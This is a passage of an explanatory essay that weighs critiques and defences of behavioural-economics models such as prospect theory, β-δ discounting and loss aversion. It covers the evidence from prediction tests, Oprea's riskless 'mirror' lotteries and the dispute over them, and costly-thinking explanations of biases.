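In both models a person still gives every option a number and chooses the option with the highest number. If β is 1, Laibson's model becomes constant-rate discounting. If λ, γ and η are all 1 and people judge outcomes by total wealth, prospect theory becomes expected utility.

Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, argue that behavioural economists promised greater realism but produced models that are implausible as accounts of how people decide. Someone who literally followed prospect theory would transform every probability and payoff in a gamble, multiply them, add up the products, and repeat this for the other gambles before comparing the totals. That is more work than expected utility requires, and few people would defend it as a description of thinking. The consumer in Laibson's model also has to search every affordable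 sequence of future consumption. Behavioural economists can reply that the models only need to predict what people choose, but that is the as-if defence Friedman gave for the model they set out to improve.

Berg and Gigerenzer describe the history of these models as a "repair program". When people refused to value gambles at their average payout, Daniel Bernoulli transformed the payoffs. When choices in the Allais problem contradicted expected utility theory, Kahneman and Tversky transformed the probabilities as well. Both revisions kept the assumption that people weight the possible outcomes and add them up.

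There is some evidence that people often don't trade one good off against another. For example, house hunters may rule out any home under 2,000 square feet, however cheap it is. A standard utility function doesn't allow this, because enough of one good can always make up for a loss of another. Berg and Gigerenzer point out that in such a function for ice cream and time with one's grandmother, some quantity of ice cream will make up for hardly ever seeing her.

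Critics also complain that behavioural economists still judge choices by the axioms of rational choice, but this complaint applies to the advice economists give rather than to their descriptions of behaviour.

The as-if charge matters more for some uses of a model than for others. An employer who only wants to forecast how many recruits will stay in a plan can use a model that predicts the number correctly for the wrong reasons. The charge matters more if she changes something that did not vary in the data used to estimate the model, because she then has little reason to expect the same parameters to hold.

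### Fitting old data and predicting new data

A model with more parameters can nearly always fit existing data better, so Berg and Gigerenzer want such models tested on how well they predict new data. They cite work by Eduard Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig on 100 pairs of gambles. Prospect theory matched the majority choice in 99 per cent of the pairs when its parameters were fitted to those choices, but in only 75 per cent with the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman had estimated in 1992.

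The priority heuristic, a rule with no parameters to estimate, matched 85 per cent. A person using it first compares the worst outcomes of the two gambles. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, she takes the gamble with the better worst outcome. If not, she compares the chances of those worst outcomes, and if these differ by at least ten percentage points, she takes the gamble whose worst outcome is less likely. Otherwise, she takes the gamble with the bigger top prize.

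In Savage's gambles, Gamble 1 pays at least $500,000 and Gamble 2 may pay nothing. The difference between these minimums is more than a tenth of the largest prize, $2,500,000, so someone following the rule takes Gamble 1. Gambles 3 and 4 may both pay nothing, and their chances of doing so, 89 and 90 per cent, are too close to decide the choice. She therefore takes Gamble 4 for its bigger prize. The rule produces the Allais pattern without weighing or adding.

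Prospect theory can also produce the pattern, but only with some parameters. Using the Zurich estimates of γ and η in the 1992 version of the theory, Gamble 2 is worth 0.254v(2.5) + 0.596v(0.5), with prizes in millions. Gamble 1 is worth v(0.5), so it is worth more than Gamble 2 only if v(2.5) is less than about 1.59 times v(0.5), which requires α to be below 0.29. The Zurich estimate of α was 1.056, which implies that people choose Gambles 2 and 4, a pair that expected utility also allows. Levine makes the same criticism using Allais's original figures. The Zurich subjects were valuing lotteries for modest sums, so perhaps α should be lower for millions, but then someone has to specify in advance how α changes with the stakes.

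Another of Levine's examples doesn't work. He says that the Zurich estimates imply people would prefer a coin flip between $9,700 and nothing to a sure $5,000, but that nobody he has asked does. The formula he prints implies the opposite preference, since it gives the sure $5,000 a value of about 8,056 and the coin flip about 7,433.

The heuristic's lead over prospect theory also calls for some caution. Gigerenzer helped to invent the heuristic. It predicts which of two gambles people will take but not how much either is worth to them, so it would be of little help to an insurer deciding what to charge.

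### Rubinstein and Levine

In *"Economics and Psychology"? The Case of Hyperbolic Discounting* (2003), the economist Ariel Rubinstein argued that the kind of experiment that refutes constant-rate discounting refutes hyperbolic discounting just as easily. He suggested that people often compare options by similarity. On this account, 26 weeks and 30 weeks seem much alike to people in Keren and Roelofsma's experiment, so they look at the money and choose the larger sum, $192. "Now" and "in four weeks" do not seem alike, so the delay carries more weight. Rubinstein concluded that economists should study how people reach decisions instead of altering the discounting formula.

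Keren and Roelofsma's experiment also produced results that are hard to reconcile with the β, δ model. They offered another 100 people the same payments, but with only a 50 per cent chance of receiving any money. If people multiply by probabilities in the usual way, this halves the value of both options and should not affect their choices, because half of $175 is still more than half of $166. Yet the share taking the earlier payment fell from 82 to 39 per cent when that payment was immediate. With payments in 26 and 30 weeks, the share was 33 per cent, so most of the present bias had disappeared.

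Levine concludes that if the first set of choices needs a new model, the second needs the old one. People may instead distrust promises, as the man offered $100 or $110 might have done, and making both payments uncertain would then remove the advantage of money in hand. In that case β reflects caution as well as impatience, and a planner who treats it as a measure of weak self-control could be badly mistaken.

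Levine also offers an explanation that keeps constant-rate discounting. People know whether they need cash today but not whether they will need it in 26 weeks, so they may take money now and still plan to be patient later. He concedes that this doesn't explain why some people deliberately restrict their future choices, since someone who is merely unsure what she will want should keep her options open. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that health club members with long-term contracts paid about $17 a visit when they could have paid $10 at the door. Levine, who has worked on models of self-control, accepts this as some evidence that people were trying to commit themselves to exercise.

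Levine's main defence of standard theory is that it works well in the situations economists care about most, where people have experience. He and Thomas Palfrey had students at the University of California, Los Angeles, vote in fifty small elections each. Members of the winning side got a prize, and voting had a cost that varied from person to person. Calculating the cost at which voting stopped being worthwhile required solving equations by computer, but Levine thought the students could learn from repetition, and he presents the experiment as one of the theory's successes. The result is less reassuring about pensions, because a new employee can't practise by joining a plan and retiring many times over.

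Levine's strongest objection to prospect theory is that it leaves the reference point undefined. A worker who expects a 5 per cent pay rise and gets 2 per cent has gained if the reference point is last year's salary, but lost if it is the salary she expected. An economist who can choose between these after seeing how she reacts can explain almost any reaction. Levine prefers a model published by George Constantinides in 1990, in which people become used to a level of consumption and dislike falling below it, so past consumption fixes the reference point. Behaviour in this model also depends on context, so Levine objects only to reference points that are left unexplained.

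### Small changes that travel

Behavioural economists have a reasonable answer to part of this. Every useful model leaves things out, and adding one parameter to a familiar model makes it easy to see what the addition contributes. Berg and Gigerenzer accept that this allows clean tests, since a researcher can estimate β and check whether it differs from 1. Rabin has argued for "portable" extensions, which economists can use in different settings without redesigning them. An economist who estimates β from gym attendance could then test whether the same estimate predicts credit-card borrowing.

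Such tests require some restraint in choosing explanations. Hayden and Ellis complain that behavioural economists usually explain a particular finding with one or two modifications to the rational choice model and ignore the rest. When parties to a lawsuit fail to bargain after a court order, for instance, some economists cite the endowment effect and others cite norms of fairness. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has said when to expect one rather than the other.

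Thaler has a further answer to those who want economists to model the process of choice. Herbert Simon suggested that people stop searching once they find an option that is good enough. *Behavioral Economics Anomalies*, Markus' Academy's summary of a talk Thaler gave with the economist Alex Imas in October 2025, reports that the two take this idea seriously but think economists lack good models of it, and so cannot yet tell how its predictions differ from those of maximisation.

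### How much prospect theory predicts

Two people can give different answers about the same lottery, so no model that uses only the prizes and probabilities will predict every answer. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, allow for this by comparing a model's error with two others. One is the error of a naive rule, here that people value a lottery at its average payout. The other is the error of a lookup table that predicts, for each lottery, the average answer other people gave. Completeness is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieves:

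completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − lookup error)

They used 8,906 certainty equivalents from the Zurich experiment, covering 179 students and 50 lotteries. They estimated each model on nine-tenths of the answers and predicted the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had predicted every answer. The average squared error was 103.81 for the naive rule, 99.67 for expected utility, 67.38 for prospect theory and 65.58 for the lookup table. Prospect theory's completeness is therefore 36.43 / 38.23, or 95 per cent, against 11 per cent for expected utility.

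This only partly meets the demand for prediction, because the held-out answers concerned the same 50 lotteries. Every lottery had two prizes, and Fudenberg and colleagues warn that the figure may not hold for more complicated ones. The figure also provides no evidence about loss aversion. No lottery combined a gain with a loss, so the researchers left λ out of the model. Their estimates of α for gains and its counterpart for losses were both close to 1, which suggests the improvement came largely from the decision weights.

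A very flexible model might fit any data well. To check this, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, generated 100 sets of random answers to the 25 Zurich lotteries over gains, requiring only that each answer lie between the lottery's two prizes and that a clearly better lottery not get a lower answer. They fitted each model to every set and divided its remaining error by the naive rule's. The average of these ratios is the model's restrictiveness. A model that can match anything scores 0, and one that does no better than the naive rule scores 1.

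| Model | Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | α | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Prospect theory | α, γ | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Prospect theory | γ, η | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Prospect theory | α, γ, η | 0.95 | 0.29 |

With all three parameters, prospect theory removed 95 per cent of the naive rule's error on real answers. It also removed an average of 71 per cent on made-up answers, which makes the 95 per cent much less impressive. The version with only γ and η seems preferable, because adding α raises completeness by 0.04 but lowers restrictiveness by 0.20. Expected utility rules out far more behaviour, including most of what the students did.

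Prospect theory's flexibility is less of a problem with harder lotteries. Its restrictiveness rose to 0.50 on lotteries with three possible outcomes, so a good fit there would be stronger evidence for the theory.

### Parameters fixed in advance

Einsiedler takes into account that economists who use prospect theory consider some parameter values more likely than others. She drew values from distributions based on earlier research and used them to predict the Zurich answers about gains without fitting. Her naive rule is the midpoint between the two prizes, so her scores can't be compared with those in the table. Fitted to the data, prospect theory scored 0.972 and expected utility 0.616. With parameters from earlier research, they scored 0.641 and 0.521.

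Prospect theory thus lost a third of its completeness when she could not adjust it to the data, while expected utility lost only 15 per cent. Berg and Gigerenzer were right that fit exaggerates what the newer model can do. But prospect theory still predicted better than expected utility, and better than using the average payout, which scored 0.493. Parameter values drawn evenly from the whole permitted range scored −0.495, worse than the midpoint. Economists' knowledge of the parameters therefore matters as much as the formula. The test was not completely independent, because the Zurich study was among the 166 papers that supplied the 812 earlier estimates.

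Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, reviews how models perform in new settings. Isaiah Andrews and colleagues compared economic models of risk with machine-learning algorithms that can fit almost any pattern. The algorithms predicted better within one dataset, but the economic models did better when researchers estimated them on one dataset and tested them on another with different lotteries. This suggests that the economic models capture something general, as their defenders claim. But economic models do much worse than machine learning at some other tasks, such as predicting choices between pairs of lotteries or the value people put on lotteries with unknown probabilities.

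All of these figures concern risk, so they don't support the β, δ model of discounting. Answering Rubinstein's and Levine's objections to that model requires separate evidence.

### The anomalies tested again

In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler and Imas (2025) revisit the magazine-style columns on anomalies that Thaler began writing for economists in the 1980s. Thaler defined an anomaly as a result that is hard to explain by rational choice and stable preferences without implausible assumptions. For the new edition, Thaler and Imas repeated each chapter's main experiment. According to Markus' Academy, they found that essentially all the anomalies held up, including the endowment effect and preference reversals, in which people rank two options differently depending on how the experimenter asks.

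They also collected evidence from outside the laboratory, to answer economists who didn't care what students do for small sums. The book's title refers to the fact that the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. In a review of the book, Lucky describes a study of pairs of firms that fought to take over a third, in which the losers' shares later outperformed the winners' by 24 per cent. Imas and his colleagues found that professional fund managers showed some skill in choosing shares to buy, but did worse when selling than if they had sold holdings at random.

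These retests make it very hard to dismiss the anomalies as flukes. They give less support to the behavioural models, because an experiment can refute constant-rate discounting without supporting β and δ. Thaler and Imas do not claim otherwise. Lucky reports that they see no paradigm shift in economics and expect no behavioural theory ever to be as general as the standard one.

### The dispute over loss aversion

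Loss aversion is the best-known part of prospect theory, and the mug experiment is the most famous evidence for it. Sellers valued a mug at about 2.3 times what choosers did, as if losing it counted that much more than gaining it. That ratio is close to the average loss-aversion coefficient (λ) in Brown and colleagues' survey, which draws mostly on choices about money. The agreement is encouraging, but researchers still disagree about what causes the gap between sellers and choosers.

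Plott and Zeiler accept that experimenters can reproduce the gap between what people will pay for a good and what they will accept to give it up. But they conclude from their own experiments that it does not reflect "a fundamental feature of human preferences", in a passage quoted in the forum post *Is the Endowment Effect Real?*. They suspect that subjects misunderstand how the experimenter will use the prices they state, and they found no gap for mugs after careful training. Dietmar Fehr and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 and the gap remained, according to FORRT's *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The atlas lists no other attempt. Misunderstanding now looks less likely as a full explanation, but a gap that survives training could still have a cause other than loss aversion.

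David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that inertia explains much of the evidence for loss aversion. Someone who sees little difference in value between a mug and a few dollars may just keep whichever she has. The distinction matters to an employer with a pension plan. If recruits stay out because contributions feel like a loss, the employer can take the contributions from future pay rises, as Save More Tomorrow does. Automatic enrolment will work if recruits just never get round to the form, whether or not contributions feel like a loss.

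Behavioural economists also haven't settled what people measure losses from. Keith Marzilli Ericson and Andreas Fuster reported in 2011 that people's expectations could serve as the reference point, which would have answered Levine's complaint. FORRT's *Expectations as Endowments* lists one replication, from 2016, which did not find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. One failed replication doesn't refute the idea, but it leaves economists without a dependable rule for locating the reference point.

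Levine cites another experiment, by Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Joaquim Silvestre, against prospect theory. They gave people money and waited several months before asking them to gamble with it, so that losses would feel real. People's willingness to take risks depended on how much was at stake rather than on whether they stood to gain or lose. This counts against the claim that people seek risk when facing losses. But it doesn't show that losses and gains of the same size matter equally, which someone who rejects loss aversion has to establish.

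Markus' Academy reports that loss aversion varies across people and settings, and that researchers do not yet understand why. Imas hopes that work on limited attention and memory will explain the variation. Until then, an employer who wants to predict how her staff will react to lower pay cannot safely rely on a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) estimated from experiments in which students traded mugs. She would do better to test the change on some of her own recruits first.

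## What it takes to explain a departure rather than record it

An employer who tests a pension change on some of her recruits will learn what it does to them, but not why. If she later redesigns the form or hires a different kind of worker, she has to test again. If she could explain the first result, she might know what to expect.

The economist Jason Collins thinks behavioural economics has too few explanations of this kind. In *We don't have a hundred biases, we have the wrong model* (Works in Progress, 2022), he points to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 cognitive biases and effects, and calls them 200 deviations from the wrong model. He compares the list to Earth-centred astronomy. Jupiter sometimes appears to reverse its course across the sky, and to account for this, astronomers added a smaller circle, an epicycle, to its orbit. They had to add more corrections to fit other observations.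 Once they put the sun at the centre, the reversals had a simple explanation.

Collins concedes that Ptolemy's astronomy was useful. People made workable predictions from its tables for more than a thousand years, and a list of biases can likewise suggest things for an employer to try. He also accepts that a theory of human decisions is unlikely to be as simple as a theory of orbits. But even a theory that covers only a few of the 200 effects has to explain them rather than just name them.

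### What a name leaves out

About half of the recruits at the company Madrian and Shea studied would apparently have kept whichever pension default they were given. Attributing this to status quo bias, the tendency to stick with the existing arrangement, doesn't explain it, because the evidence that the recruits had this bias is that they stuck with the existing arrangement. Behavioral Scientist's *There Is More to Behavioral Economics Than Biases and Fallacies* makes the same point about mugs. The endowment effect is the name for the fact that sellers ask for more than buyers will pay, not the cause of it.

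An explanation would describe a process that leads recruits to keep the default, predict when they will stop doing so, and preferably account for some other behaviour as well. Madrian and Shea's two suggestions, procrastination and taking the default as advice, partly do this. If recruits are putting off the paperwork, a deadline should weaken the default, and a note explaining that the company picked the contribution rate arbitrarily should make little difference. If they are taking advice, the note should matter more than the deadline. Procrastination might also account for late tax returns. "Status quo bias" describes both cases equally well, so an employer cannot use it to choose between a deadline and a note.

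An economist with a long enough list of biases can account for any result after seeing it, and Collins writes that "if you can explain everything, you explain nothing." He imagines someone deciding how much to save for retirement, who might be loss averse, present biased, overconfident or several other things, some of which push in opposite directions. Whatever the person does, one of these biases can account for it.

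He also has evidence that knowing the list does not help people much with prediction. In one very large study, researchers tried 53 ways of getting people to go to the gym more often. Health experts, behavioural practitioners and members of the public all guessed which would work best, and their guesses were unrelated to the results. In a similar study of vaccination, behavioural scientists also failed to predict the results, although members of the public had some success. Wrong guesses can cause trouble outside research too. Behavioral Scientist describes how United Airlines replaced its staff bonuses with a lottery for large prizes. People often prefer a small chance of a large sum to getting its average value for certain, but the staff were furious, and the airline restored the bonuses within days.

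By contrast, some experiments with chimpanzees have helped identify when the endowment effect occurs. Sarah Brosnan and her colleagues found that chimpanzees were reluctant to swap one food for another, but not one toy for another. They were reluctant to swap tools for getting at food when the food was available, but not when it was unavailable. The researchers suggested that the effect evolved because swapping food is risky when the other party may not complete the trade. This hypothesis fits the results, but the researchers proposed it in response to them, so it still needs to be tested on new results.

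### Rough estimates

One family of explanations begins with the fact that people judge many quantities only roughly. Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford built a model in which a person perceives sums of money roughly and corrects for this by combining her impression of a sum with her knowledge of the sums that usually turn up in such choices. If a sum strikes her as unusually large, she suspects she has overestimated it and lowers her estimate.

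The consequences are easiest to see with a formula. Suppose that her errors are proportional to the sum, so that she is as likely to misjudge $100 by $10 as $10 by $1. If m is the typical sum and X the true one, her estimate will on average be close to:

estimate = m^(1 − k) × X^k

This leaves out a constant that is the same for every sum. The number k measures how reliable her perception is:

k = variance of the sums / (variance of the sums + variance of her errors)

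Both variances are on a logarithmic scale because the errors are proportional. With perfect perception, k is 1 and the estimate equals X. If the variance of the sums is four times the variance of her errors, k is 0.8.

If the typical sum is $10 and she can choose between $10 for certain and a coin flip that pays $20 or nothing, she estimates the $10 correctly but estimates the $20 as 10^0.2 × 20^0.8, or $17.41. Half of that is $8.71, so she takes the certain $10. The prize would have to be about $23.80 before the coin flip seemed as good. She looks averse to risk, but she is choosing the option with the higher average payout by her own estimates.

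The model also predicts when this apparent caution will grow or disappear. If the sums are easy to take in and k rises to 1, she will accept the coin flip for anything over $20. If she is tired or hurried and k falls to 0.6, she will hold out for about $31.75. The ratio she requires doesn't depend on the size of the stakes, so with k at 0.8 she also wants $2,378 before she will give up a certain $1,000. This avoids the Rabin paradox, since she can be cautious about small sums without a utility curve that bends absurdly sharply.

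Shrinking an estimate in this way is sensible, even though it biases the estimate. With k at 0.8, it reduces her average squared error on the logarithmic scale by a fifth. Collins argues more generally that people want to minimise error, and that bias is only one component of error. Statisticians deliberately bias their models for the same reason.

Someone who perceives every sum perfectly, but whose utility from a prize of X is X^0.8, would also refuse the coin flip until the prize reached about $23.80. An economist who saw only the average choices could not tell the two people apart. She would have to repeat the gamble or make the sums easier to grasp. If she repeated it, the person with rough perception would sometimes answer differently. If she made the sums easier to grasp, that person should become bolder, while the other should stay as cautious as before.

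Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber apply a similar idea to people who are unsure how to value a gamble and so move part of the way towards a default answer. Suppose the default is a 50 per cent chance, and a person gives it a weight of 0.2 and the true probability 0.8. She then treats a 10 per cent chance as 18 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as 82 per cent. For a prize of $25, she values the small chance at $4.50 instead of $2.50, and the large chance at $20.50 instead of $22.50. If she faces a loss of $25 instead, she will pay up to $4.50 to avoid the small chance but only up to $20.50 to avoid the large one.

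She thus seeks risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoids it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. Kahneman and Tversky called this the fourfold pattern, and prospect theory reproduces it with decision weights. Enke and Graeber derive the weights from a person's uncertainty about her own reasoning, and find that the same uncertainty helps explain why people adjust their beliefs too little when they receive new evidence. Their account has the kind of economy Collins asks for, since one cause helps explain both patterns.

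To test the idea, researchers ask people how confident they are in their choices. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, asked 600 people to choose between gambles and then rate possible reasons for any lack of confidence. For half of the risky choices they asked about, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Someone can be sure that betting on a coin is a good choice, for example, without being sure of winning. A top-rated reason suggested that the person thought she might have chosen wrongly, such as by using an unreliable shortcut, only 22 per cent of the time, or 38 per cent with a question worded more like Enke's. Low confidence is therefore poor evidence that people have made a mistake, although it may still predict how they behave, as Enke and Graeber found.

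### Lotteries with the risk taken out

If people misjudge gambles because gambles are hard to evaluate, they should also misjudge things that are equally hard to evaluate but involve no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by showing people sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 were empty. When the set was a lottery, the computer opened one box at random and paid out its contents, giving a 90 per cent chance of $25. When the set was a "mirror", as Oprea calls it, the computer opened all the boxes and paid the average, $22.50 for certain.

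A mirror worth $22.50 is worth that much to everybody, however they feel about risk, so anyone who would swap it for a certain $18 would lose $4.50. Oprea had each person value 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, some starting with the lotteries and others with the mirrors. In the main experiment, with 184 people recruited online, the fourfold pattern was 97 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

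People also showed something like loss aversion with mirrors. In one set, 50 boxes each took away $10 and 50 each added a sum that Oprea gradually raised. When that sum was $14, the mirror paid $2 for certain, yet many people preferred nothing until the sum was higher. By Oprea's measure, loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. People who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to depart further from the average payout with lotteries, with a correlation of 0.68. If the patterns came purely from attitudes to risk, people should show them in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14 per cent did.

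Difficult arithmetic does not seem to be the reason. The results barely changed when Oprea used four boxes instead of 100 and, in some tasks, the rounder sum of $20. Money and training made some difference. With university students playing for five times as much, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both lotteries and mirrors. Among these students, the pattern was 82 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was only 54 per cent as strong. Oprea suspects that many people decide at the outset that careful evaluation is not worth the trouble, and guess casually instead. He concludes that the patterns are largely mistakes, and that governments should not treat them as preferences when designing policy.

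### The argument over the mirrors

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data and came to a different conclusion. Simonsohn explains on the blog Data Colada that 75 per cent of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. One question asked about a mirror with $16 in half its boxes and nothing in the rest. That mirror pays $8 for certain, but someone who mistook it for a lottery would say it had an even chance of paying $16. Among the 25 per cent who made no errors, the median person valued mirrors at exactly their payoff and lotteries much as prospect theory predicts.

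Simonsohn adds that confused people can produce the fourfold pattern without following any rule. Suppose that four people in five value a 10 per cent chance of $25 at $2.50, and the fifth picks a number at random between nothing and $25. Random answers average $12.50, so the group's average is $4.50. For a 90 per cent chance, it is $20.50. These are the same figures as for the person who gave even odds a weight of 0.2. An economist looking only at averages therefore could not tell whether everybody was somewhat unsure or a fifth of them had stopped paying attention. The median distinguishes the two cases, because it stays at $2.50 and $22.50 if most people answer correctly.

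Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the median obscures too much. Even among people who made no errors on the questions, the average valuation of every mirror in the disputed tasks departed from the true value in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three-quarters of the departures went that way. He also denies that the questions measure confusion during the experiment. They were meant to train people, who could not continue until they answered correctly, and the error rate for mirrors fell by more than half from the first question to the last. People who made many errors in training also departed further from the average payout in lotteries, where they had no riskless task to misunderstand. Oprea takes this as a sign that they made little effort.

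Oprea's point about training is good, but the three-quarters figure doesn't help him much. For a 10 per cent chance of $25, a random answer between nothing and $25 will be too high nine times out of ten, so careless answers would lean in the predicted direction too. People who are careless with lotteries would also tend to be careless with mirrors, which could produce the correlation. Oprea could reply that carelessness is how people respond to a task that is tedious to do properly, and that this is what he means by complexity. To that extent, the two sides agree about what happened in his experiment but disagree about whether we can learn anything from it about earlier ones.

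Simonsohn thinks Oprea's result tells us little, because the participants were unusually confused. About 21 per cent of them gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier experiments. He prefers a plain choice between, say, $2.50 for certain and a 10 per cent chance of $25, because random answers would split evenly and so could not create a preference for the gamble. Wu used such choices in an experiment and found that people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. Oprea cites another follow-up, by Ferdinand Vieider, in which choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries.

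Bernheim and colleagues have the most informative evidence on this. They offered 999 people choices between a certain sum and a chance of winning $30. The certain sum was always a dollar above or below the gamble's average payout. In the riskless version, the second option paid a fixed amount that people had to work out, such as 0.8 × $30. The third of participants who simply made their choices took the certain sum 76 per cent of the time in the risky version and the corresponding option 64 per cent of the time in the riskless one. Anyone who did the sums correctly in the riskless version would have taken that option half the time. So far, this resembles Oprea's result.

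The other participants first had to fill in a table showing what each option would pay in each case. In the riskless version, they made mistakes in 11 per cent of choices, compared with 24 per cent among those who had no table. In the risky version, they still took the certain sum 74 per cent of the time. Prominent reminders that a task involved no risk also greatly weakened the pattern in riskless choices. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that people had mostly mistaken the riskless tasks for risky ones. If so, their errors in those tasks don't show that their caution about real gambles was a mistake.

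This is strong evidence against treating all caution about small gambles as confusion. It doesn't refute Oprea's claims about loss aversion, which Bernheim and colleagues did not test. The table is also an imperfect check. A quarter of the mistakes in riskless choices came from people who filled it in correctly but still chose the smaller sum, perhaps because they did not trust their arithmetic.

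Peter Wakker, an economist who has written a textbook on prospect theory, objects instead to Oprea's presentation of complexity as an alternative to that theory, which is how most economists who cite Oprea have read him. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), Wakker points out that Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the patterns prospect theory describes were rational or peculiar to risk. In 1979 they wrote that such departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences", and they based the theory partly on how people perceive brightness and temperature. Wakker thinks complexity is one reason why prospect theory works. On his reading, Oprea has helped to explain the pattern that Kahneman and Tversky's formulas record, so evidence for the explanation also supports the pattern.

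### When thinking is costly

People who settle for a casual guess may be making good use of their time. Psychologists call a way of thinking resource-rational if it gives the best results a person can get after allowing for the effort it takes. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and their colleagues used this idea to explain anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just considered.

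One explanation of anchoring is that a person starts at the anchor and adjusts her estimate in steps, each of which takes time. Suppose the anchor is 64 away from the best answer, the one she would reach with unlimited thought, and each step halves the remaining distance. The first step removes 32 of the error, the second 16, the third 8 and the fourth 4. If a step is worth her time only when it removes more than 5, she should stop after the third. Her estimate is then still 8 away from the best answer, on the side nearer the anchor, and a psychologist who compares the two will record a bias.

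The account predicts that the bias will vary with the penalties for thinking time and for error. If the penalty for each step doubles to 10, she should stop after two steps, still 16 away. If the penalty for error doubles instead, she should take a fourth step, which leaves her 4 away. Lieder, Griffiths and their colleagues varied the two penalties separately in experiments on numerical estimates. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was high and more when the penalty for error was high, whether the anchor was their own first guess or a number supplied by the experimenters.

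Lieder, Ming Hsu and Griffiths give a similar explanation for another bias, the availability heuristic, which leads people to judge an event more likely if examples come easily to mind. As Works in Progress describes their argument, someone facing a risky decision cannot consider every possible outcome, so she considers a few. If she picks ten in proportion to their probability, she will overlook a one-in-a-thousand disaster about 99 per cent of the time. She therefore does better to think about extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants, even though this makes her overestimate how likely they are. Collins adds that the habit may serve people less well now that the news is full of extreme events.

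One explanation thus covers two biases that Wikipedia lists separately. Collins's own complaint should also alert us to a risk in it. An economist who can choose the cost of thinking after seeing what people do can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Levine similarly complained that a movable reference point could explain almost any reaction to a pay rise. The anchoring experiments avoid this problem because the researchers set the costs themselves, but nobody has measured these costs for most decisions outside the laboratory, such as choosing a pension.

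### One insurance policy and several reasons for buying it

For a planner, two explanations of the same behaviour can call for different policies. Suppose that each year a driver has a 10 per cent chance of $1,000 worth of damage to her car and a 10 per cent chance of $200 worth. Her insurer offers one policy with a $300 deductible, meaning that she pays the first $300 of any damage herself, and another with a $200 deductible that costs $15 more. She pays the extra $15 for the lower deductible, although it saves her $100 in one year out of ten, or $10 a year on average.

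She may have treated a 10 per cent chance as 18 per cent, in the way Enke and Graeber describe, so the lower deductible seemed worth $18. In that case, the government could help by making insurers state the average yearly cost of each policy in dollars. Or she may understand both policies and be willing to pay $5 to make a bad year less bad. Then she has bought what she wanted, and a nudge towards the cheaper policy would make her worse off.

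Another possibility is that she likes the second policy because it is simpler. With the $300 deductible, she might have to pay nothing, $200 or $300 for repairs, but with the $200 deductible she pays either nothing or $200. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, model people like this by subtracting a term from expected utility:

value = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ) − c

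Here c depends on how the probability is divided among the outcomes, or in one version only on how many different outcomes there are. It does not depend on how much money is at stake. A positive c means that complexity makes the gamble less attractive to the person, and a negative c means that she gets some enjoyment from the gamble itself. A government cannot decide what to do about the driver from the formula alone, because that depends on what c reflects. If it reflects the effort of comparing policies, a clearer comparison could reduce it. If the driver just dislikes having many possible bills to think about, that is a taste like any other and needs no correction.

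She may also have skipped the calculation and picked the lower deductible because that has usually served her well. Lieder and Griffiths would point out that this could be a sensible use of her time. Bernheim and colleagues would still call her choice "improvable", a word they prefer to "mistake" because such a choice can be sensible. A consumer agency could do the calculation once and publish it for thousands of drivers, none of whom would have found it worth doing alone.

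We cannot tell from the purchase alone which of these drivers we are looking at. An insurer could find out more by giving some customers the yearly averages and seeing whether they still buy the lower deductible. If most of them switch, confusion or a shortcut probably explains why they chose it before. If they do not, the case for leaving them alone is stronger, though some may have ignored the figures or not known how to use them. A government that introduces a cheaper default just because drivers overpay for low deductibles has not checked why they choose them.

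### Predicting choices without explaining them

A computer model could predict the driver's purchase without identifying any of these causes. In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and their colleagues published Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. For people whose choices were not in its training data, it predicted behaviour better than psychologists' specialised models in almost every experiment. Its predictions also held up in some experiments whose story or structure the researchers had changed.

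This is a considerable achievement, but none of Centaur's billions of parameters stands for confusion or a taste for simplicity. Critics, including the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, also doubt that it reaches its predictions the way people reach their choices. Bowers and his colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a short-term memory test, while people manage about seven. If the model departs so far from human limits on a task unlike those it was trained on, a planner should hesitate to rely on it for a policy nobody has tried.

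Centaur can still help people looking for explanations. If it predicts some choices much better than a psychologist's theory does, the theory must be missing something, and she can examine those choices to find out what. But if the confused driver and the cautious driver buy the same policy, the accuracy of a forecast won't show the difference between them.

### What a brain scan could settle

Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, first posted in 2025, argues that neuroscience could answer some of these questions by showing what happens in the driver's brain. Brain measurements can help us choose between two models of how a person makes decisions, but they cannot show which of her choices are good for her.

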